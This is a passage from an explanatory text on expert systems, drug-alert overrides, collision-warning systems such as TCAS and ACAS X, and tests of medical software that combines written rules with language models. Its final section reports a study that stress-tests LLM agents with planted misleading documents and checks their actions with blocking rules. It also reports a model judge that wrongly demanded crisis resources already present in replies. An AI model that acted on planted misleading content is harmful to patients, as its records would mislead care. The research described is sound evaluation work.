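The team chose its next problem, advising on chemotherapy for patients enrolled in cancer treatment studies, with these obstacles in mind. Stanford's oncology clinic began using the resulting program, ONCOCIN, on a small scale in May 1981. Each study had a written protocol, so much of the knowledge was already on paper, but oncologists had to add what to do in unusual cases. The team also designed the program to avoid reasoning with uncertain evidence.

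ONCOCIN's developers studied how information moved through the clinic before they wrote the program. Physicians there filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit. ONCOCIN displayed the same sheet on a screen, so using it replaced the paperwork rather than adding to it. Physicians could fill in the entries in any order and leave most of them blank, but the program needed the white-cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiotherapy to determine the treatment. One program accepted the entries while a second worked out the treatment, usually finishing by the time the physician stopped typing. The process took five to seven minutes, and physicians learned it in a half-hour training session.

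The designers still misjudged some of what physicians would tolerate. At first the program annoyed them by interrupting with extra questions, so the team moved these to a later part of the sheet and made them optional. The program also required a reason for every change to a recommended dose, even when a physician had only rounded it to suit the size of a pill. The team's oncologists then defined a range for each drug within which physicians did not have to give a reason. When users asked for printed progress notes, which saved them from dictating their own, the team added a printer. This immediately made the program more attractive, although its medical advice had not improved.

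ONCOCIN's builders reported that it covered too few patients to be part of the clinic's daily routine. They employed a data manager who trained the physicians and was on hand whenever the system was running, and they found this role crucial. The English hospitals that tried the Leeds program had relied on research assistants in much the same way.

### How specialists' knowledge became rules

The written protocols spared ONCOCIN's builders much of the work of knowledge acquisition. Most projects depended on a knowledge engineer, a programmer who questioned specialists and turned their answers into rules. An invented example, based on MYCIN's rule about burns, shows the usual cycle:

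1. The engineer learns the field's vocabulary from textbooks and asks a specialist how she would treat a particular patient. She says that she would cover *Pseudomonas* because the patient has burns.
2. The engineer asks about what she has left unsaid, such as how serious the burns must be and how strongly they count as evidence.
3. The engineer writes a rule with a certainty factor and runs the program on old cases. For a man whose burns healed ten years ago, it recommends a strong and fairly toxic drug.
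4. The specialist sees the mistake and adds that the burns must be recent. She had not mentioned it before because no colleague would need to be told.
5. The engineer changes the rule and runs all the earlier cases again, in case the change has spoiled an answer that used to be right.

Two people with scarce skills had to repeat this cycle for each new piece of knowledge. INTERNIST-1 took 15 person-years to cover about 500 diseases, or roughly seven working days per disease.

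Specialists also describe their own reasoning imperfectly. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of methods, warns that builders tended to put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' accounts of how they solve problems. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, give examples of engineers who interviewed badly and misunderstood what they were collecting. Patel and Shortliffe (2014), in *Human-Intensive Techniques*, describe interviews and other methods, including shadowing specialists at work and inferring what they know from what they do. Language models can now draft rules from written guidelines, which shifts more of the specialists' effort to checking those drafts.

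### An anthropologist in the laboratory

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who wrote that paper with one of MYCIN's creators, spent long periods observing and interviewing engineers in academic laboratories that built expert systems. Roy summarises her findings in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course on the history of computing.

The engineers thought it was obvious what knowledge was, and that a person either had it or lacked it. They counted as knowledge only what a specialist could state in an interview and an engineer could write as a rule. They took it to be stored in one person's head and valid everywhere, so most projects relied on a single specialist to represent a whole field. They left out common sense, as well as tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state or do not think to state. They also left out what a hospital's staff know collectively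 through their routines and division of labour. They seldom watched specialists at work, where they could have noticed some of this knowledge. Such omissions can make a program less accurate in a new hospital, as may have happened with the Leeds program.

Forsythe saw the same habit in how engineers described their own jobs. They mentioned designing and programming, but not the meetings, correspondence and fund-raising she watched them do. In her view, people who leave such work out of descriptions of their own jobs will also leave it out of a program meant to do someone else's. She thought this helped to explain why expert systems tend to fail abruptly when a case falls just outside their rules, a problem the engineers regarded as purely technical.

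Her fieldwork makes this explanation plausible but does not test it. A test would compare programs built from interviews alone with programs whose builders had also watched the specialists at work. Roy objects that not everyone in AI shared the views of the engineers she met. He discusses a 1993 paper in which Davis and colleagues described any representation of knowledge as a stand-in for the real thing that inevitably leaves something out. Roy suspects that the engineers had a narrow idea of knowledge because their software accepted only rules.

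### Skill that may not consist of rules

In the 1980s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, raised a more radical objection, arguing that expert skill does not consist of rules. Beginners follow rules, like a learner driver who changes gear at a fixed speed. After long practice, a driver recognises a situation as similar to many earlier ones and responds without working anything out. When an engineer asks experts for their rules, they can offer only those they learned as beginners, so a program that applies them may become competent but not expert. The brothers cited a study in which eye tracking showed that flight instructors did not scan the cockpit instruments in the fixed order they taught their students.

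The sociologist Harry Collins came to a related view through fieldwork among physicists. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Some of what they learned from these people had just not been written down, and some was manual skill. Collins later gave most weight to knowledge that people have only as members of a community, such as what sounds natural in a language or when other drivers will give way. He argued that expert systems appear to work because their users supply this knowledge without noticing. A physician using MYCIN, for example, had to understand what each question meant and decide whether an odd result was worth entering.

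Knowledge engineers can address part of this problem. *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* reports that some philosophers distinguish weak tacit knowledge from the strong kind, which cannot be put into words. The specialist's knowledge about healed burns in the example above was of the weak kind, since she could state the condition as soon as she saw the program go wrong. The Dreyfuses' argument depends on the strong kind, which better interviews would not recover.

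The builders replied mainly that MYCIN had prescribed about as well as specialists, and that a program need not think like a physician to do that. This is a good answer about prescribing. But much of the skill the critics had in mind lies in examining patients, picking out the findings that matter and putting them into words, which the patients' own physicians had already done.

Some of MYCIN's builders later partly accepted the objection to stating expert skill as rules. They had always known that physicians knew more than the program, but had assumed that the rest was just more rules. Many knowledge engineers also stopped describing their work as extracting knowledge from an expert's head and began describing it as building a model with the expert, for a program that would support people rather than replace them. Learned models avoid the objection in its original form, because nobody has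 to state the skill as rules.

### Keeping XCON's rules current

The Dreyfuses accepted that rules could match people at configuring computers, since DEC's technical editors also did the job by working through the possibilities. According to Middlesex University, DEC had failed to write a conventional program for this job before turning to McDermott. XCON ran into difficulty later because the facts it relied on kept changing. DEC regularly introduced new components, and each one might alter where the others could go.

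XCON had about 750 rules when McDermott's group delivered it in 1980. Soloway (1987) reports in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day.

We have no published cost per change, so these estimates are rough. If finding, altering and testing one rule took half a day, DEC would have needed about seven people working on changes full-time. If each change cost $1,000, the annual bill would have been $3.1 million, well below the estimated $25 million a year that the program saved. A hospital could hardly justify the same effort for a program that a few physicians consulted now and then. However, it would not need to revise half its rules each year, because most medical knowledge changes more slowly than a computer maker's catalogue.

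Changes also become harder to make as a collection grows, because one rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition. When the number of rules grew eightfold, from 750 to 6,200, the number of pairs that might affect each other grew almost seventyfold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. Most pairs are unrelated, but whoever changes a rule has to find the ones that are related. The MYCIN team had valued being able to add a rule without rewriting the program, and at 500 rules they largely could. Soloway describes XCON, at 6,200 rules, as performing satisfactorily but becoming ever more difficult to change.

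DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it, which was expensive. DEC was still writing the new version, so Soloway could assess only whether it was likely to be easier to maintain.

Nobody kept MYCIN's rules up to date after 1978, when the team kept the system only for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years, drug companies had introduced third-generation cephalosporins, antibiotics that worked against many kinds of bacteria and were less toxic than older drugs. The new drugs changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN had no rules about them. It could still have printed the rules behind each recommendation, but a physician could not have learned from them that a better drug was available.

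## Records of alerts, collision warnings and accidents

Hospital prescribing software logs each alert and what the prescriber did about it. Investigators can use aircraft recorders to reconstruct what a warning system advised and how the crew reacted. These records come from ordinary work, where a wrong response can kill someone, and the largest cover millions of decisions.

### Drug alerts that prescribers dismiss

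A drug alert comes from a rule with very few conditions. When a physician orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record. A typical rule, in plain words, is:

> If the new drug is ibuprofen and the patient already takes the blood thinner warfarin, then display a warning about bleeding.

Other rules compare the order with the patient's allergies, age or kidney function, check the dose, or look for a second order of the same drug. The physician can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu.

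In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals near the top of that range, where software generated 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million drug orders and staff overrode 95% of the alerts. Inpatient orders triggered more than three alerts each on average. Staff recorded no override reason for 37.7% of alerts.

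A high override rate does not show that prescribers were wrong. To find out, reviewers (usually pharmacists or physicians) read patients' charts and applied written criteria based on guidelines. They counted an override as appropriate if the prescriber's reason was acceptable under those criteria. The most common reasons were that the physician would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The ranges below come from the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list. (Their abstract gives different limits for some types, such as 27% rather than 12% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts.)

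| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Same drug ordered twice | 82–98% |
| Allergy | 83–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 14–57% |

The lowest and highest figures for interactions both come from intensive care units. Patients in these units can hardly differ enough between studies to explain the gap, so it probably comes from differences in which alerts the software displayed and how strictly the reviewers defined "appropriate".

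Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. The specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions had agreed little more often than chance, but each had used a personal standard. Shared written criteria make agreement much easier, even when the criteria are poor.

Removing unimportant alerts may reduce the share that prescribers override. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened the rules to remove clinically unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts, a much higher share than in the Saudi hospitals. Reviewers assessed 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158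 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage. Prescribers who override less often may choose more carefully, so the 68.2% figure may not apply to everyone in those practices.

### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

The interaction rule above correctly identifies whether a patient takes both drugs, but not whether the combination will harm that patient. Serious harm is rare for most combinations, so even a rule that predicted harm accurately would produce mostly false alarms.

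Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 orders would seriously harm the patient, and that a rule flags 95% of the harmful orders and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Harmful orders | Safe orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |

Only 19 of the 518 alerts (3.7%) concern a harmful order, so a physician who dismisses every alert unread will be right about 96% of the time. If the rule caught all 20 harmful orders, the share of true alerts would rise only to 3.9%. If it instead flagged 1% of safe orders rather than 5%, the share would rise to 16%.

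A physician who dismisses all of these alerts may still be making a mistake. Under the threshold formula for treatment, she should act on an alert when the probability that the order is harmful exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of changing a harmful order and C is the harm of changing a safe one. If B is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The probability here is 3.7%, so she should change all 518 orders unless she knows something about the patient that the rule leaves out, even though 499 of the changes will be unnecessary.

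A careful reviewer could therefore approve of 499 of her overrides by looking at what happened to the patients, or of none by looking at the expected harm. Often, though, she has more information, for instance that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. This is a common version of Meehl's broken leg, and software that checked for it could avoid many false alarms.

### How TCAS chooses between climbing and descending

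Collisions between airliners are far rarer than drug reactions. The equipment that warns of them, whose instructions pilots must follow, is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The United States has required it on certain commercial aircraft since 1993, and Europe has required it since 2000. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency, describes how the version called TCAS II works:

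1. The equipment sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
2. From a series of replies, the computer works out how fast the aircraft are closing and whether the other one is climbing or descending. Every second, it recalculates how long they have until they are closest together.
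3. Above 20,000 feet, if that time falls below 48 seconds and the aircraft will pass too close vertically, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". This is a traffic advisory. They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre.
4. If the time falls below 35 seconds, they hear an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". This is a resolution advisory.

The rules use time rather than distance because fast aircraft need more room. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots will meet in about 51 seconds. At half that speed they would have 101 seconds and would not need a warning yet.

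The rules choose a direction that avoids making the two flight paths cross, so if the other aircraft is slightly higher, the advisory is to descend. The two TCAS computers also exchange their choices by radio, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The designers assumed that a pilot would react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which moves an aircraft about 750 feet in the remaining half-minute. If both crews comply, the aircraft end up about 1,500 feet apart.

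If the gap does not grow, TCAS can issue a stronger advisory to climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute. It can also reverse the first advisory, but only if at least nine seconds have passed since it was issued and at least four remain. The aircraft must also already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and that direction must lead to a larger gap than the old one. The designers made reversals rare because pilots would soon stop trusting equipment that often changed its advice.

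### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Zurich air traffic control was handling both aircraft, which had been flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace from two workstations with separate radio frequencies. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were off because technicians were working on the system. The controller was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, and he gave his instruction at least a minute too late to keep the two aircraft properly separated.

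| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe receives an automatic warning of the conflict and tries in vain to telephone Zurich |
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The Zurich controller instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot remarks, "It says climb"; the captain replies, "He is guiding us down" |
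| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either source of advice could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely. The controller's instruction, although late, might also have worked. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew descended in response to TCAS, as their procedures required, while the Tupolev's crew descended on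 the controller's instruction.

The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised, because the equipment sent nothing to the ground and he learned of advisories only if a pilot reported them. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

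TCAS never reversed its advice, because the two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and stayed less than 100 feet apart. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed the advice, and Eurocontrol calculated that this would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction.

### Which instruction comes first

The Tupolev's captain had reasons to trust the controller. The aircraft's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory but did not explain what to do when a controller ordered one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, and the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their best judgement. The crew had studied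 TCAS in a classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator. BFU thought the captain may not have known that TCAS would normally give the other crew the opposite instruction.

BFU concluded that pilots should not have this choice, because in the last half-minute they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS. The aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres per second in the dark, too fast for either crew to avoid the other by sight. Zurich's radar image updated only every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS recalculated the danger every second. Overruling a program is justified only if the person has information that the program lacks, and here the captain had less. He also could not predict what the other crew would do unless both followed the same rule.

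In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless complying would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now also tells pilots to respond to a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with air traffic control, according to a presentation by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB (2026).

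Pilots do not always respond as the designers assumed. The Boeing reached the required rate of descent about 14 seconds after the advisory, while its copilot was away from his seat, and BFU judged that its crew had reacted correctly. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported on advisories recorded near Boston. The TCAS design relies on pilots responding within five seconds, but only about one response in eight was as quick and as strong as the design assumed. Most of the others were in the right direction but slower or gentler, and in about a quarter of cases the aircraft moved the opposite way. Some of those pilots may have seen the other aircraft, which can be a good reason to depart from the advice in daylight.

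### A table in place of written rules

The design of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, allowed from the start for pilots who respond slowly. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules and thresholds by hand and adjusted them when simulations or accidents exposed a weakness. For ACAS X, they describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer calculates the best advice for every situation.

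The calculation extends the formula for expected harm. Engineers divide encounters into a very large number of situations, each defined by such things as the time left, the vertical gap, the vertical speeds and any advisory already in force. They estimate the probability of moving from each situation to another in the next second. They also assign costs, with a very high cost for a collision and small costs for issuing an advisory or changing one. The computer then starts at the moment of closest approach and works backward, one second at a time:

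expected cost of an advisory = its immediate cost + Σ (probability of next situation × lowest expected cost from there)

The aircraft carries the results in a table. In flight, the equipment's measurements are imprecise, so it estimates the probability of each situation the aircraft might be in. It looks up the penalty for each possible advisory in each situation, weights the penalties by probability and issues the advisory with the lowest total, or none if issuing no advisory has the lowest total.

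The pilot's response is one of the probabilities. In each second after an advisory, the model includes some chance that the pilot has begun to comply and some chance that the pilot has not. An invented example shows why this matters. Let a collision cost 10,000 points and an advisory 10. Two aircraft are converging, but in 98% of such encounters one of them turns away by itself within five seconds. An advisory now would certainly prevent a collision, at a cost of 10. The alternative is to wait five seconds and issue one only if the danger remains. If pilots always respond at once, 1% of these late advisories end in a collision, and

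expected cost of waiting = 0.02 × (10 + 0.01 × 10,000) = 2.2

so it is better to wait. If pilots are often slow, and 10% of late advisories end in a collision, then

expected cost of waiting = 0.02 × (10 + 0.10 × 10,000) = 20.2

and it is better to warn the crew now, even though 98% of these early advisories will be unnecessary.

This method keeps the probability of an outcome separate from its severity. MYCIN's specialists had mixed the two when they raised a rule's certainty factor because the infection was deadly. If engineers decide that needless advisories matter more than they had thought, they can change one penalty and recompute the table. But nobody can read the table the way a specialist could read MYCIN's rules. Engineers have to find its mistakes by running simulated encounters, and the simulations can be wrong in the same way as the model used to compute the table.

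### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives the NTSB's account of what the controller and crews did.

One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although there were enough staff to separate the two jobs. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequency. The helicopter's crew had reported seeing the jet and been given permission to avoid it by sight. About 20 seconds before the collision, an automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower. The controller asked whether the crew had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for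 0.8 seconds during this instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew again said that they could see the jet.

The NTSB thought the controller probably did not expect a conflict, because pilots who say they can see other traffic nearly always keep clear of it. Homendy cites an experiment in which experienced tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds, on average, to notice various abnormal events. An alert that leaves 20 seconds may therefore come too late even for a controller who takes it seriously, since he still has to reach a crew by radio.

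The jet carried TCAS II, and Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the NTSB's presentation on the aircraft's systems, reports that its crew heard a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. No instruction to climb or descend followed. TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing, and the collision happened at about 278 feet above sea level. The equipment worked as intended, because its designers had chosen those limits to reduce nuisance alerts near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together. The airline's rules prohibited pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew could only look for the helicopter in the dark. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB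 Issues DCA Final Report*.

NTSB investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment. The results were:

| Change | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, on the jet | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision down by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, on the helicopter | Risk of a near collision down by more than 50% |

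ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS II, so fitting it to the jet would still not have produced an instruction to climb or descend. Most of the gain in the second row comes from changing one hand-written limit, which the engineers had carried over from TCAS II. Wagner does not estimate how many extra nuisance alerts a lower limit would cause, and the designers' original reason for the limit still applies. If crews landing at a busy airport received needless instructions to climb every week, they might begin to ignore them, as physicians often ignore drug alerts.

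The NTSB recommended that the FAA require aircraft to move to ACAS X. It also wanted displays to show which way nearby traffic is heading, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), an article by the American airline pilots' union ALPA. Besides collision warnings, the safety issues in the investigation included the design of the helicopter routes, the controller's workload and the heavy reliance on pilots seeing each other.

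### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American system that detects and shoots down missiles and aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down one American and one British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy missile site.

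The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its inquiry and kept the full report secret. The batteries were meant to stop ballistic missiles, but could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The software classified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Electronic identification, by which a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio query, performed very poorly. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed this, since training exercises had exposed the problem many times.

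The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of its Tornado found that the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world and not just those that Iraq might have. The crew operating the system had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on general threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

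The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The two mistaken shootings amount to an error rate of about 0.005% of flights, but 18% of the targets in the summary that the batteries fired at (two of 11) were friendly. The Defense Science Board found that the largely automatic way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft.

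The board recommended repairing the identification system, improving the exchange of information between air defence units, and giving operators more oversight and control. This last recommendation is nearly the opposite of BFU's, which left pilots less freedom to decide. The difference makes sense given what each person could know. A pilot with a resolution advisory has little useful information that TCAS lacks, and safety depends on two crews acting predictably. A Patriot operator could have known much that the classification rules left out, such as where friendly aircraft were flying and which missiles the enemy owned.

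In practice, however, the operators often lacked this information. The board described a battery on the battlefield as "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own headquarters. An operator who has more control but sees only the software's classification has no good grounds for overruling it. The recommendation about control therefore depends on the one about information, and a crew with a minute to decide also needs practice in using the added control and the information.

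### Warnings that ended well

Investigators study encounters that end in a collision much more often than those in which a crew follows a warning and lands safely. Even when an airline reports a successful manoeuvre, nobody can be sure that the aircraft would otherwise have collided. Many would have missed each other anyway, because TCAS warns crews well before a collision becomes certain.

Accident reports are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a particular mistake is. Pilots near Boston flew against an advisory in about a quarter of the recorded cases without colliding, presumably because the other aircraft usually kept out of the way or was never going to hit them. Judged from the Überlingen accident alone, the same mistake would look almost certainly fatal. To estimate how much compliance reduces the risk, researchers would need to know how often pilots comply and how close the aircraft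 come in each case, including the uneventful ones. The Patriot summary is unusual in giving the number of successful engagements and friendly flights as well as the mistakes.

Hospital logs contain every alert, but usually not what happened to the patient afterwards, and only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm from drugs. The logs also omit dangerous orders that matched no rule. Reviewers also concentrated on overrides. If automation bias led a physician to accept a mistaken alert and withdraw a drug that the patient needed, the log would record it as a success.

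Better records of collision warnings are technically possible. In 2004, BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way for aircraft to send each resolution advisory automatically to air traffic control. BFU wanted controllers to know what TCAS had instructed the crew to do, which the controller in Zurich never found out. If these messages were stored alongside radar tracks, researchers could also count the advisories that pilots followed and those they ignored without anyone being hurt.

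## Tests of systems that combine written rules with learned models

The designers of ACAS X kept a hand-written altitude limit around a table that a computer had calculated. Developers now also combine written rules with other kinds of program, mostly language models, to get medical software that can process ordinary prose but still has rules that specialists can correct. Recent systems divide the work in four ways:

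- A language model proposes an answer or an action, and written rules check it.
- A language model drafts rules from a guideline, and specialists correct them.
- A language model handles the conversation and picks out the facts, and a rule engine decides.
- Specialists choose the features, starting beliefs and data for a statistical model.

Most of the tests used only stored or invented cases.

### Rules that check a model's output

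In this design, the model reads a patient's record and proposes an action, such as saving an entry. The software checks the proposal against the rules before carrying it out. If the proposal breaks a rule, the software blocks it and returns the reason. The model can then try again.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models that wrote radiology records for invented patients. Of the 48 cases, 43 had a second version in which one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Three radiologists had agreed beforehand what each record should contain, and a scoring program compared the models' records with that standard. No clinician used the records. An error counted as serious if it could have immediately affected the patient's care.

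| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | |
| 11 written rules added | 16.7% | −2.8 points (−6.1 to +0.5) |
| Rules and a second language model as checker | 13.2% | −6.2 points (−9.5 to −3.0) |

The evidence for the rules alone is borderline. The interval in the table includes zero, but an analysis of the same runs using odds showed a reduction that chance would not easily explain.

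In one case, a rule caught a model's error. A CT scan had revealed an unexpected clot in the arteries of the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the treating physicians. According to an X-ray report from the day before, a different finding had been passed on by telephone. The model copied this statement into the entry for the CT scan, which would have suggested that the physicians already knew about the clot. The rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The model then removed the statement and requested that someone inform the physicians.

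The rules could check where a statement came from, but not whether it was true. In cases with a misleading document, the models opened that document in 83% of runs, whether or not they went on to make a serious error. So they had usually read the misleading statement but failed to recognise it as wrong.

The rules also stopped correct actions, which accounted for 125 of their 196 blocks (64%). About half of these mistaken blocks came from a single rule that rejected any claim about a task's status that nobody had written a check for. The mistaken blocks did little harm in the simulation because the models revised their entries. If a person had to review each block, the rules could cause the same trouble as hospital drug alerts.

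Rules have an advantage when the task is to apply a fixed standard. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes four safety checks that two clinicians defined for the replies of mental-health chatbots. A program applies them to sixteen facts about each reply, such as whether it mentions a crisis line. The researchers also had a language model, Llama 3.3, judge the replies from the text of the rules. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the model judged that 55 still needed one. When asked only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55, so it had misapplied the rule rather than misread the replies. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

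### Language models that draft rules

A language model can take over part of knowledge acquisition, which used to require long interviews with specialists. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn British cancer guidelines into rules. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them (such as "the patient has" or "offer"), and finally wrote rules using both lists. One of the rules, in plain words, is:

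> If a patient is 60 or over, has lost weight and has at least one of seven other symptoms, such as back pain or new diabetes, then consider an urgent CT scan.

Three clinicians compared each rule with the original recommendation. For lung cancer, they judged about 55% of the translations fully correct, against 58% when the model wrote the rules in a single step. Chance could explain that difference. The model rarely invented content. It more often left out details, such as the word "urgent" or the requirement to do a scan before draining the bile duct rather than after.

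Gupta and colleagues then ran the rules for pancreatic cancer on 20 written cases. According to their published counts, the program produced 59 of the 77 recommendations it should have and seven it should not have. They attribute most of these errors to mistakes the model made when extracting facts from the case descriptions, not to the rules. The cases used only about 64% of the rules, so the rest were untested. Gupta and colleagues think expert review is still necessary and the system is not ready for clinics.

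Models are less reliable without a guideline to work from. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, had eight models write rules for judging how ill COVID-19 patients were. When the instructions did not name the measurements to use, the models instead wrote rules for deciding who might have COVID-19. When the instructions did name the measurements, the researchers tested the resulting rules on 3,277 stored sets of readings from 109 patients. Average agreement with a rule set written by senior clinicians ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the instructions. The test does not show which rules were right when the results differed.

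A model's draft is less useful the more work it takes to correct. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts checked rules that a model had written to detect attacks on computer networks. Skilled reviewers found the faults, but less skilled ones struggled. One participant thought an engineer would have to research the security flaw from scratch before fixing the rule.

Reviewers also differ. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), a study of software tuning, two experts reviewed the same draft. Both approved six rules, but one rewrote two others that the second marked as uncertain and left out. The program did equally well against its rivals with either set of rules, so the disagreement did no visible harm. It might do harm in a field where one missing rule can kill a patient. Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the time needed to correct a draft with the time needed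 to write the rules by hand, which is the comparison a hospital would most want.

### A language model for the conversation and rules for the decision

Noora Health, a non-profit organisation, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly from Indian families with a pregnant woman or a new baby. Its nurses need to find the emergencies quickly. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe a program called TRACE that sorts the messages as follows:

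1. A language model translates the message into English.
2. The model matches it to a list of 184 symptoms and picks out facts such as the stage of pregnancy. Clinicians supplied 745 everyday phrases to help, such as "bleeding ho rahi hai" for vaginal bleeding.
3. A rule engine applies 231 rules written by clinicians to the symptoms, these facts and the patient's stored profile. For example, a baby that moves less than usual is an emergency after the first three months of pregnancy but not before.
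4. A nurse sees the result and can change it.

The researchers compared TRACE with two simpler systems on 427 stored messages. Clinicians had classed 147 of them as emergencies. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| System | Emergencies found, of 147 | False alarms, of 280 other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
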